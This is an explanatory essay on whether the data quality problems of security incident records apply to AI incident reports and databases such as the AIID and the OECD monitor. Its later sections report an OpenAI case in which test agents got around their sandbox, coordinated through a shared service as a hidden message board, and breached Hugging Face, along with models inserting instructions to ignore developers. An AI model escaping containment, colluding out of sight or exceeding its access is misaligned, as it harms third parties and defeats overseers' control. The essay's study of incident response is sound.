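# Do the data quality problems of security incident response carry over to AI incident reports and databases?

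## Incident response, incident records and AI incident databases

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, removing and recovering from a harmful event in a computer system, such as a break-in or a ransomware infection. Responders also keep records of this work, which others later read to work out how to prevent future events. Researchers who study security teams have argued that the records often serve these readers badly because the teams focus on getting the system running again.

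AI systems also have incidents. A coding agent may delete a company's production database, or a faulty facial recognition match may help send the wrong person to jail. The companies involved can keep their own notes, some incidents reach a regulator or the press, and several public databases collect them. The question is whether these AI records have the weakness that researchers describe in security records and, if so, whether the cause is the same.

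### The phases of incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a cybersecurity incident broadly, as anything that actually or imminently endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. An event can therefore qualify before it has hurt anyone. For example, an attacker who obtains an administrator's password at a software provider has caused an incident, even if no customer's data has leaked yet.

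*How Good is Your Data?* (Grispos, Glisson and Storer, 2019) lists the six phases usually used to describe incident response: preparation, detection, containment, eradication, recovery and a final follow-up or feedback phase. Suppose an employee opens an infected attachment. The company has already prepared by writing a plan, training its staff and setting up backups. Detection starts when a monitoring tool raises an alarm or a colleague complains of locked files, and somebody confirms that an attack is under way. The team contains the attack by cutting the infected machines off from the network. It eradicates the cause by deleting the malicious program and closing the hole that let it in, then recovers by restoring the files and putting the machines back into service. The follow-up starts only after everyone can work again and the pressure has eased. The team writes its reports, meets to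 discuss what went wrong and tells management what should change, and the company uses the results to prepare for future incidents.

The follow-up also supplies threat intelligence, which is evidence-based knowledge about threats that an organisation uses to make security decisions. Much of it comes from commercial providers and public sources, but Grispos and colleagues point out that an organisation's own response team is also a source. The team's investigations uncover the internet addresses from which attackers control infected machines, and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. If a responder records a file's fingerprint, rather than just writing "malware removed", a colleague can search every other machine in the company for the same file. Wrong or outdated entries also do harm, since a colleague may block an address that the attacker abandoned months ago.

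The sequence of phases is somewhat out of date. NIST's previous edition, from 2012, drew incident response as a cycle, with a separate stage for lessons after recovery. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and that teams usually finished responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise that teams should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, and their new model feeds lessons from every stage into continuous improvement. If anything, this makes the written record matter more, because a team that shares lessons during an incident shares whatever it has written down so far, before it has had time to fill the gaps.

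### Four tests of a record

Grispos and colleagues borrowed four data quality dimensions from older information systems research to judge records of this kind. The examples come from their case study of the security team at one Fortune 500 financial company.

- Accuracy concerns the difference between the information that belongs in the record and the information that somebody actually entered. The company's form had fields for the contact details of the person handling the incident, and staff often entered the details of the person who had reported it.
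- Timeliness fails when information is wrong because it is out of date. Responders at the company described systems that kept data only briefly, so that the data could be gone or changed by the time they got to it.
- Completeness means that nothing is missing. The form had a field for lessons learned, which staff often left empty.
- Consistency means that everyone records the same kind of thing in the same way. Some entries gave the day before the month and others the month before the day, so "03/04" could be 3 April or 4 March.

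A record can be complete and still be wrong. A check that only counted empty fields would approve the form with the wrong person's telephone number. Catching the mistake takes validation, which means checking a recorded statement against independent evidence before relying on it. In this case, someone would have to ring the number. Lack of validation is therefore a separate problem from lack of detail, since an unchecked record may be long, detailed and even correct.

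### What counts as an AI incident

There is no single definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its editors' guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." that implicates an AI system. The system need not be the only cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

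The word "alleged" matters because the database records what public sources claim without determining whether every claim is true. A near miss ordinarily means any event that could have caused harm but did not. For "near harm", Atherton and McGregor also require that something outside the system prevented the harm. This includes a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually excludes one that detects its own fault and shuts down.

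The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines AI incidents differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and expressly include near misses in that category.

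One case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, falls on different sides of the two lines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an AI system reportedly flagged an older patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the alert set off a protocol that included intravenous fluids. The nurse saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, and the fluid could have ended in her lungs. In the *Scientific American* article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, he refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. For the AIID this is an incident, since people outside the system prevented the harm. Under the OECD's wording it should be a hazard, because the patient did not receive the fluids and the account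 describes no injury. (That is an application of the definition to the case, not a label taken from an OECD entry.)

The same entry has a small data quality problem in its date field. The episode took place "a few years" before the article, but the editors had no exact date, so they used the day of publication, 17 February 2026. They disclose this in a note, but anyone who counts incidents by year from the date field alone will put this one in the wrong year.

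Laws that require companies to report incidents use their own, mostly narrower definitions. Disagreement over definitions harms learning most in the case of near misses, which can reveal a dangerous condition before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

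### The public databases

Editors compile the AIID largely by hand. They collect source documents, mostly news articles, court filings and similar material, and write a short entry for each event, which can cite any number of sources. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries from February through April 2026. Many described older events that the database had missed, some of which turned up because he had been searching news sources in southeastern Europe. Atherton calls the entries a snapshot of the public record and a fraction of what happens.

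The OECD's monitor, known as AIM, is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then do the same for the individual articles, and the group receives the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

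This method produces many entries, and in early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Some entries are odd. The OECD's *AI System Halves Sepsis Deaths at Florida Hospital* (2026) concerns a tool that, according to its summary, saved nearly 900 lives. The machine-written explanation describes a positive health outcome, which would make the event neither an incident nor a hazard. Another entry combines real breaches of Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network, and labels the whole an incident. The AIID's editors would normally leave out both the test and the forecasts of economic disaster that AIM lists as hazards. Readers can therefore learn very little about how often AI causes harm by comparing the two databases' totals.

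Two other collections come up often. The AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as covering events that have become public and that cause or could cause harm. The AI Incident Tracker, from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies incidents by cause (who or what was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened) and by type of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

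### From internal record to database entry

Information about an AI incident can pass through three kinds of record. The internal record is what an organisation writes down for itself: system logs, notes, and perhaps a postmortem, which is a written analysis made after the event has ended. The incident report is an account that the organisation sends to an authority or publishes. Last comes the database entry, which somebody else usually writes from whatever is public. (The AIID uses "incident report" for any source attached to an entry, including a news article. The narrower meaning applies here.)

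Detail can be lost at each step between an incident's logs and its database entry. An engineer's log might show every command that an AI agent ran in the hour before it deleted a customer's files. The company's report to a regulator might give the cause in a paragraph, and the database entry might record only that the files were gone. None of these is necessarily a bad record, since each has different readers. The content of the company's report depends heavily on the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices that shape such a system, including who submits and who receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement even on the purpose of the reports. A report meant to explain the cause of an incident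 needs far more technical detail than one meant to tell an authority that an investigation may be worthwhile.

Database entries can also bypass the chain. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer primary documents, such as regulators' notices and company disclosures, when these are accessible and clear, but often there are none. The Nevada entry is based on a magazine's account of what a nurse experienced, not on the hospital's files. A reader of the database cannot tell whether the hospital investigated the alert thoroughly or wrote nothing at all, so a sparse public entry is poor evidence of a sparse internal record.

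### The security claim in three parts

Grispos and colleagues begin from earlier research in which many organisations concentrated on eradication and recovery and gave less attention to learning. From this they reason that the data may be unfit for in-depth learning, and that poor data will make for poor threat intelligence. The argument contains three claims:

1. Responders put repair first.
2. Their records are therefore thin or unchecked.
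3. Later analysts cannot learn from those records.

One of these three claims can be true without the others, although together they make a plausible story. Responders may care only about repair while automatic logging preserves everything an analyst could want. Records can also be thin for reasons other than haste. The form at the Fortune 500 company had two date fields and did not explain the difference, which would have confused even a handler who was not in a hurry. An organisation with poor records may still learn if the people who handled the incident talk to the people who can fix the underlying problem. Even when records are excellent, outsiders cannot learn from them without access.

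The three claims apply somewhat differently at each stage of the chain. Inside an AI developer, all three apply much as they do in a security team. Pressure to repair the fault may still affect a report to an authority, particularly if the report is due while engineers are working on the fault, but so may the questions on the form and the company's willingness to answer them. Database editors do no repair work, so repair can affect their entries only through what other people failed to write down earlier. An entry may also be thin simply because the editor had only one newspaper article to work from. This limits what analysts can learn from such entries. For instance, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes and tracks how the share of media coverage moves between them, which is useful but falls short of explaining why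 systems fail.

So the question has to be asked separately for each claim and each kind of record, and the evidence is very uneven. Anyone can read the database entries. Reports to authorities are harder to access, and there appears to be no published audit of an AI developer's internal records comparable to the one Grispos and colleagues carried out at the financial company. Conclusions about internal records therefore have to be inferred from security teams, other industries, or what developers choose to publish.

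## What was found in security incident response, and how firm the finding is

Several researchers have studied how security teams divide their effort between repair and learning, but far fewer have read the teams' incident records. Most of the published evidence on those records comes from the financial company that Grispos and colleagues described in 2019.

### The 188 records

The researchers do not name the company, which is based in the United Kingdom. Grispos worked inside it for several months. He read the security team's written procedures and all 188 investigation records in its database, and he interviewed fifteen people who had handled incidents. The 2019 paper dates the whole case study to May to August 2013. His doctoral thesis on the same company, *On the Enhancement of Data Quality in Security Incident Response Investigations* (Grispos, 2016), dates the interviews to November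 and December 2013 and the earliest records to November 2003.

Each record was a form with 22 fields. The top part was for the date and time of the report and the duration of the investigation, and the middle part was for the case handler's contact details. The rest was for the incident's type, location and cause, and for running notes on the investigation. It also had fields for the cost, conclusion, lessons learned and preventive actions, which handlers could fill in after the investigation.

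Only one record had something in every field, and 117 of the 188 had between seven and ten blanks. This sounds worse than it is, because the form also had fields for a mobile number and a fax number, which handlers mostly skipped. It is more useful to look at which of the other fields they filled in:

| Field | Records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Investigation notes | 100% |
| Name of contact | 99% |
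| Cause of incident | 82% |
| Type of incident | 77% |
| Initial impact assessment | 36% |
| Conclusion | 29% |
| Lessons learned | 27% |
| Preventive actions | 15% |
| Cost | 13% |
| Duration | 13% |

Every record had free-text notes on what the team did, and about four in five gave a cause, but few covered what the company ought to change. "Thin records" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because the handlers wrote plenty about the investigation itself.

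Grispos and colleagues counted a field as complete if it contained anything. They did not compare the stated causes with logs or other evidence, so at most 82% of records had a correct cause. The 27% could understate how many records included a lesson, since a lesson that a handler wrote in the free-text notes would not count towards the lessons field.

Blank fields made some simple questions hard to answer. The researchers wanted to know how long the team took to resolve an incident, but only 62 records, about a third of the total, had the necessary dates. In those records, resolution took just under 12 days on average and ranged from half a day to 130 days. A manager checking whether the team was getting faster would have had only those records to use, with no way to tell whether they were typical.

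The company also had no agreed definition of a security incident. Interviewees variously defined it as a breach of policy, a loss of data, a financial loss or a threat to the availability of a service, and they said that many of the "incidents" in the database were really lesser "events". The form had a field for incident type, but the company had no list of types, so handlers made up their own. Cases of possible data loss went under at least six labels, including "potential data leakage", "exposure of live data" and "email to the wrong person", so a search for one label would have missed the cases under the others.

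The mix-up over contact details, one of the more striking results, is doubtful. The 2019 paper reports it in nearly half the records. But describing the same 188 records in his thesis, Grispos wrote that the team documented contact details only for the handler, and that the records had very little information about the people who reported incidents. These statements cannot both be right, and the later paper does not explain the difference. Until this is resolved, the wrong contact details are weak evidence of inaccuracy. This doubt does not affect the findings of inconsistent labels and missing dates.

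Whichever version is correct, such an error could go uncorrected because the procedure the researchers describe has no step where a second person checks the entries. The handler closes a case by notifying the people concerned, updating the record and storing any findings.

### Why the fields were empty

Grispos and colleagues suspect that the handlers recorded little beyond what they needed for eradication and recovery. Asked what went into the records, staff listed meeting notes, remedial actions, copies of logs and emails, and messages to and from management, but nobody mentioned the form's individual fields.

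*Security Incident Response Criteria*, an earlier paper by Grispos, Glisson and Storer on the same interviews, gives further evidence that repair took priority. Of the fifteen interviewees, thirteen had helped investigate incidents and ten had taken part in recovery, but only four had taken part in follow-up. The interviewees also described disputes with the business units that ran customer-facing systems. The business units wanted a system back in service while the responders wanted to keep examining it, and managers usually had to settle the matter.

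This is decent evidence that the company cared a lot about restoring service, but much weaker evidence that this priority is why the lessons field was blank. A better test would compare urgent cases with less urgent ones. If haste is the cause, the urgent cases should have more blank fields. The researchers do not report such a comparison, and there are several other plausible explanations.

One possible explanation is a shortage of staff. Thirteen of the fifteen interviewees said that the company had no dedicated response team and assembled people for particular incidents. Twelve knew that a written procedure existed, and five of these said that colleagues did not always follow it because they lacked time, staff and support, and because it had too many steps. The caseload was also growing, from 17 investigations in 2011 to 56 in the first eight months of 2013. An overworked team is hard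 to distinguish from the outside from a team that does not value learning, because both do the urgent work and skip the rest. Hiring more people would help the overworked team but might not help the other.

Handlers may also have lacked the information. Ten of the fifteen said the team often had trouble getting security data, because systems deleted it too soon, logs had too little detail, or outside companies gave limited help. The written procedure also didn't explain what belonged in several of the fields. Lawyers can influence what a security team puts in writing.

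Only 27% of the 188 records contained lessons, but this figure probably exaggerates the gap because some of the cases may have had no security lesson to record. When Grispos sorted the records by subject for his thesis, 41% were digital forensics work or "e-discovery", which means finding electronic documents for a legal dispute. If the legal department asks for an employee's old emails and the security team retrieves them, there may be nothing to learn about security. The 2019 paper does not separate these cases out. Even if all 50 records with lessons came from the other 110 or so cases, only about 45% of the real security cases would have lessons, and more than half would still have none.

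The thesis also has a counterexample from the same company. A separate, full-time team dealt with failures of computer services and had to restore service within two hours for the most critical ones. Although this team was under more pressure to make fast repairs than almost anyone, it had a formal review procedure for critical and high-priority incidents. Staff from the affected business units met to confirm the root cause and assign corrective actions, and senior managers had to approve the actions before the review could close. Staff may not have followed this written procedure in practice. Still, a company can evidently demand fast repair and also make someone responsible for the follow-up.

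### Where the claim about eradication and recovery comes from

The 2019 paper cites three earlier studies of response teams to support the broader claim that organisations favour eradication and recovery over learning. As Grispos describes these studies, the researchers observed rather different things.

Tan, Ruighaver and Ahmad (2003) studied an organisation whose investigations aimed mainly to "restore and recover" normal business. Managers did not encourage handlers to use investigations to improve security. They also decided whether to prosecute an attacker only after staff had fixed the problem, by which time the evidence might be contaminated or gone. This may be the most important observation in the older literature for the quality of records, because repair can destroy data as well as distract people from writing things down. Wiping an infected machine, for instance, gets the employee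 working again but also removes the traces of how the attacker got in.

Shedden, Ahmad and Ruighaver (2011), in *Informal Learning in Security Incident Response Teams*, found that handlers learned from each other by talking and by watching colleagues work, and argued that official procedures should make room for this. The study is slightly odd to cite for the view that teams neglect learning, since the handlers were learning all the time, though not through reports and meetings. That may be fine for the team, but unrecorded conversations don't help an analyst who arrives two years later or works somewhere else.

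Ahmad, Hadgkiss and Ruighaver (2012) described an organisation that followed industry guidance closely. It reviewed every high-impact incident within 24 hours of restoring service and produced a report, but it had no structured review for low-impact incidents. The researchers still concluded that it tended to focus on containment, eradication and recovery, and did not make full use of its chances to learn.

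These researchers set a high bar for learning. In an earlier paper, *Organisational learning and incident response*, Shedden, Ahmad and Ruighaver (2010) complained that when organisations do reflect on an incident, they typically stick to technical issues. The researchers in this group want what management theorists call double-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects the fault and also questions the policies and assumptions that allowed the incident. Suppose an attacker gets in through an old, unpatched server. A team that patches the server, checks all the similar ones and documents everything has done something useful, and its records might be excellent. It could still fall short of double-loop learning if nobody asked why the company was running unpatched servers. So "organisations fail to learn" in these papers does not always mean that the records are bad.

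The three studies are also not fully independent, because Ahmad and Ruighaver co-authored all of them. The 2011 and 2012 studies relied mainly on interviews, with documents as supporting evidence. As far as Grispos knew, his was the first case study to combine interviews with an analysis of a company's documents and incident database.

Hove and colleagues (2014), whom Grispos also summarises, found a more mixed picture at three large organisations. Staff at one considered a proper investigation just as important as restoring the system, because they wanted to prevent a similar attack. Another preferred a temporary fix that would get the business running again. Putting repair first therefore seems to be common, but some organisations choose differently.

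Sillaber and colleagues (2016) provide the main support for the idea that security data goes *unchecked*. They interviewed people responsible for security operations at large organisations about the platforms on which companies share threat intelligence. According to Grispos and colleagues, they found that information typed in by hand is very prone to quality problems because the platforms do little to check it on entry. They recommended automatic error checks for both internal and external sources. The problem has little to do with haste or priorities, since a responder with plenty of time can still mistype an internet address, and if the software accepts anything, the mistake reaches everyone who relies on the platform.

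### Whether "established" is the right word

The claim that many response teams put repair first can reasonably be called established, though the same claim about all teams cannot. Several case studies point that way, and the fifteen interviews are consistent with it.

The claim that the records are therefore thin or unchecked has weaker support. It depends heavily on one database at one company, with entries that are now between 13 and 23 years old, and the evidence for the causal link is what staff said in interviews. Grispos and colleagues call it "plausible" that other organisations have similar problems, and they present the study as exploratory. In the thesis, Grispos argues that the company is representative of other financial firms in its size, bureaucracy, limited resources and legal duties to report incidents. Even if it is, an ad hoc team at a bank-like company in 2013 is a doubtful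 guide to a full-time team at a technology company now, with different tools for collecting logs and managing cases.

The researchers planned to repeat the study in other organisations and industries. No such replication appears to have come out by December 2026, and neither does a comparable audit with the opposite result. The closest later work concerns a different link in the chain. Webb, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Security Learning from Incident Response*, studied a major Australian financial institution, starting from earlier research in which response teams and the people who manage security often shared too little information. They propose a process to connect the two groups. This matters for learning, but it is a problem that a company could have with perfect records. (Ahmad is a co-author here too.)

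A little direct evidence supports the claim that later analysts cannot learn from such records. Grispos went back to a set of past investigations at the company and tried to find their root causes by repeatedly asking "why?". He concluded that he could have identified deeper causes if the handlers had documented more about why incidents had happened, as opposed to what had happened. This evidence again comes from the same researcher at the same company, but he at least tried to use the data for its supposed purpose instead of only counting blanks.

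### A better form

Grispos then tried to improve the records, and the results say quite a lot about what had been wrong with them. In February 2014 the company adopted a new form, along with written definitions of "event" and "incident" and a fixed list of types for each. In place of one empty box for lessons, the form had five questions:

- What caused the incident?
- Who caused it?
- How many records, if any, were involved?
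- Which existing security controls should have prevented it?
- Which additional controls could have prevented it?

By March 2015 the team had completed 324 of the new forms. For each of the five questions, handlers had written something on 81% to 88% of the forms, compared with 27% for the old lessons field. Grispos looked beyond these completion rates, which alone would have made the new form look very successful.

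He then checked whether the entries were "actionable", meaning that somebody could use them to deal with a present or future threat. Handlers gave a usable cause for 59 of the 69 cases they had classed as incidents, but for only 43% of the 255 lesser events. Only 11 of the 324 records had a usable answer about which existing controls should have prevented the problem, and only 11 had one about additional controls. Handlers filled in these two fields more than 80% of the time but wrote something useful only about 3% of the time.

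The handlers' stated reason was that they did not know what controls the company had, not that they were busy with repairs. A different group of staff chose and installed the controls, under a policy that separated the two jobs to prevent conflicts of interest and fraud. Even a handler with unlimited time would still have struggled to answer. This seems to me the strongest evidence that the repair-first explanation is not the whole story, since these questions mattered most for preventing the next incident.

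With the new forms, the average recorded time to resolve a case also rose, from just under 12 days to more than 23. Grispos suggests that the team may have started recording its timing properly, since 317 of the 324 new records had usable dates, compared with 62 of the 188 old ones. The team could also have become slower or received harder cases, but the old records are too incomplete to tell. The new dates had problems too. In 21 records, the date the handler opened the case was earlier than the date it was reported.

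### Ten-minute retrospectives

The other remedy was the retrospective, borrowed from software development, where some teams hold a short meeting after each round of work to discuss what went well and what to change. In *Enhancing Security Incident Response Follow-up Efforts with Lightweight Agile Retrospectives*, Grispos, Glisson and Storer (2017) argue that organisations struggle to learn from incidents partly because the standard guidance offers few practical tools for extracting lessons.

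The trial ran alongside the new form and covered the same 324 cases. Grispos went to the handler's desk, usually within three days of the case closing, and asked six questions. They covered which systems the handler had needed to examine, which systems they could not examine, whom they had needed to talk to, whom they could not reach, which controls could have prevented the incident, and which changes to the process would help next time. The conversation took about ten minutes, and the handler could look at the written record throughout.

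Grispos compared the answers with the records. In 148 cases (46%) the conversation produced more information than the record, in 151 it produced the same, and in 25 the record had more. The difference was largest for possible improvements. Handlers named 36 security controls and 29 process improvements in conversation, but the records included 11 of the controls and only three of the process improvements. The handlers evidently knew things they had not written down, and they shared some of them when questioned for a few minutes.

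One manager's explanation supports the view that handlers put repair first. The manager did not expect the records to show process improvements, because handlers concentrate on eradicating problems and recovering from them rather than on how they could work better. Handlers also said that when they had several cases open, their priority was to close one and move on to the next.

However, even when Grispos interviewed them, handlers suggested a preventive control in only 30 of the 324 cases. Some lacked the knowledge to suggest one, as they had when filling in the form. But many cases may have had no new lesson, so a blank lessons field may sometimes be correct. Counting blank fields doesn't show which were correct and which were neglected. A simple way to record the difference would be to add a box to the form for "considered, nothing to add".

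The trial had no comparison group, and the person who designed the retrospectives also ran them and judged the results. Handlers may well try harder when a researcher asks them in person than when they get a calendar reminder. But each conversation covered the same case as the record it was paired with, so differences between cases are unlikely to explain the extra information.

It is less clear whether the company learned more. Three to four weeks after the relevant retrospectives, Grispos asked what had happened to the 65 improvements that handlers had proposed. The company had made 30 of them and was working on another 12. Handlers had passed 15 up to senior managers, often because the team had no authority to make the change itself. But Grispos also found that the team seldom used the extra information to learn about particular incidents, while managers often requested it for their performance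 statistics. When he carried out full root cause analyses of three live cases, the company had still implemented none of the resulting improvements months later. Better records made learning possible, but the company also needed people who wanted to learn from them and had the authority to make changes.

### What NIST changed in 2025

Grispos attributes poor follow-up to its place at the end of incident response. In the traditional "waterfall" method of developing software, testing comes last, so it is the first thing cut when a project runs short of time or money, and follow-up is vulnerable in the same way. In the earlier paper on the interviews, Grispos and colleagues therefore recommended that teams learn throughout an incident.

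The US guidance has since moved the same way, shifting to continuous improvement in the 2025 edition by Nelson and colleagues. Lessons from prevention, detection and the response itself now go into a category called Improvement, where the organisation analyses and prioritises them, then uses them to adjust the rest of its security work.

NIST also stopped describing in detail how to respond to an incident, because it says the details change too often, and vary too much between technologies and organisations, for a single static document to cover. This is sensible, but it leaves organisations to work out more of the practical details themselves, including what their responders should write down and who should check it. The new model is advice, so it doesn't show that organisations have started following it. A company could also adopt it in full and still ask its incident handlers about security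 controls they have never heard of.

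## The view that AI developers repeat the pattern

One reason to expect the same problem at AI developers is that their responders work in much the same conditions. They take turns on call, rely on alerting tools, and have colleagues waiting for a broken service to come back. Many of their incidents also involve familiar problems such as exposed passwords and faulty software. If handlers at the financial company left the lessons field empty because the next case was waiting, handlers at an AI company would presumably do the same.

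AI developers may even be in a worse position than security teams. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automatic monitoring of AI systems can produce a large number of alerts, which people then have to check. No system for recording near misses is widely adopted, so a handler who decides that an alert is harmless may never open a case. Grispos could measure missing information at the financial company by counting the blank fields on its forms, but that method wouldn't work for near misses at a developer that has no form for them.

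So far this is only an argument from analogy, and no audit of a developer's records exists to test it. The best direct evidence of how a developer's responders behave is one unusually well-documented case at OpenAI.

### From the June alert to the July disclosure

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents that could run programs and use other tools by themselves. Their test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got around its controls, exchanged messages through a shared software service, and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

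OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which came out on 26 August 2026, gives the dates of the response:

| Date | Events | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The shared service went down, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw |
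| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running with the fixes in place | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity involving internal accounts | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
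| 20–21 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's own agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The repair in early July was fast. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, and a rebuilt service was online by 01:16, less than six hours later. They also removed the shared credential that the agents had misused and blocked the routes the agents had used to gain control. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to the supplier, which could then fix it for other customers.

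But within about a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. The repair had fixed the weakness that the responders found, but it didn't address why so many agents were looking for weaknesses or how they were sharing what they found. It fell short of double-loop learning because it left unquestioned the assumption that each agent worked alone.

It is less clear that pressure to resume work explains the restart. The hacking tests resumed two days after responders found the compromise, which looks hasty now. But the technical report does not describe anyone pushing for a quick restart, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, says only that the tests resumed once the fixes were in place. The staff may have been in a hurry or may have believed that the problem was over.

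OpenAI also discovered the breach partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, the alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have connected the attack to OpenAI, since its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

### Missing records or missed warnings

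The timeline fits the claim that responders put repair first, but it fits the claim about thin records poorly. When OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage before putting a rebuilt version into use. This reduced the risk of a repair destroying evidence, which Tan and colleagues had observed. The precaution could easily have mattered, because rebuilding the service cleared the agents' message board from the live system.

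Preserved files also helped to solve the case. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. The later investigation reconstructed some events to the minute, going back to April, and OpenAI gave two outside research organisations about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By contrast, the handlers at the financial company often could not get the logs they needed.

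Some staff also knew about the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The responders who followed up the alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, in early July neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

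This looks like a failure to escalate, that is, to pass a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Thin notes may also have contributed. If the June responders wrote a full account of the message board and nobody opened it in July, the record was adequate and the company failed to use it. But if they wrote only that the alert came from a hacking test and needed no action, anyone who looked up the case in July would have found an entry as unhelpful as "malware removed". OpenAI's description of what its leaders knew is compatible with either version.

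Telling them apart would require the notes from 27 June, which OpenAI has not published. The notes may still become public, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

A system for recording near misses might have helped in both versions. On 27 June the on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the test. Once the answer to that is no, it is easy to skip the separate question of whether anyone else needs to hear about the event. A near-miss procedure would have required somebody to file the event and somebody else to review it, even though the test carried on. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving an incident's technical logs along with its organisational context, including who approved what and how warnings travel upwards.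 OpenAI had much of the technical material, but the public still knows very little about how the staff made their decisions.

Other incidents at OpenAI are similarly ambiguous. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases of misbehaviour by the company's models, which it disclosed on 16 September. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. That delay does not establish when OpenAI itself noticed, because some of the cases may have gone unnoticed in the logs until the company searched millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour after the breach. The logs were evidently detailed, since for one case OpenAI could identify 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to ignore its developers.

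In one case, OpenAI also used its records for the purpose Grispos had in mind. After another model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which this had happened, with new safeguards switched on, to see whether they would catch the misbehaviour. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a test requires records detailed enough to recreate the situations.

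### How far hindsight excuses the delay

OpenAI defends itself partly by appealing to hindsight. Its technical report concedes that, looking back, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the security research firm IANS, quotes a version in which the signals "should have" done so. Unlike "should have", "could have" leaves room for the view that the responders acted reasonably with what they had.

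The events of June give this view some support. A test of hacking ability will naturally set off hacking alerts, so when the responders traced the alert to such a test, they may have thought they had explained it. It would help to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

Jake Williams, a practitioner who advises IANS, says that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the service and still failed to add monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS adviser, thinks the published details make OpenAI look worse, though she appreciates that it published them.

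The defence that the risks were clear only in hindsight is much weaker for what happened after 5 July. By then responders had evidence that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of the service, and they had it two days before the tests resumed. They could have seen that the rebuilt service needed close monitoring without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Williams may credit OpenAI with more shared knowledge than it had, since the people who understood the message board were apparently not the people running the July response. This makes individual staff look less reckless, but it does not make the organisation look much better.

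IANS recommends deciding in advance which unexpected agent behaviour counts as an incident, then isolating the agent and investigating before restoring its access. Following this advice on 5 July would have meant delaying the restart until someone could explain what the agents had been doing. The preserved storage would have been an obvious place to look for an explanation.

### What OpenAI changed

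OpenAI's planned changes to incident response deal mainly with escalation, so the company seems to have reached a similar diagnosis. Its technical report announces four additions to an existing response plan:

- a severity scale that determines when staff must escalate, with triggers that include attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents
- a protocol for passing on misbehaviour, whether a monitor or an employee notices it
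- a clearer list of the teams that must take part in the response
- rules on who may decide to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

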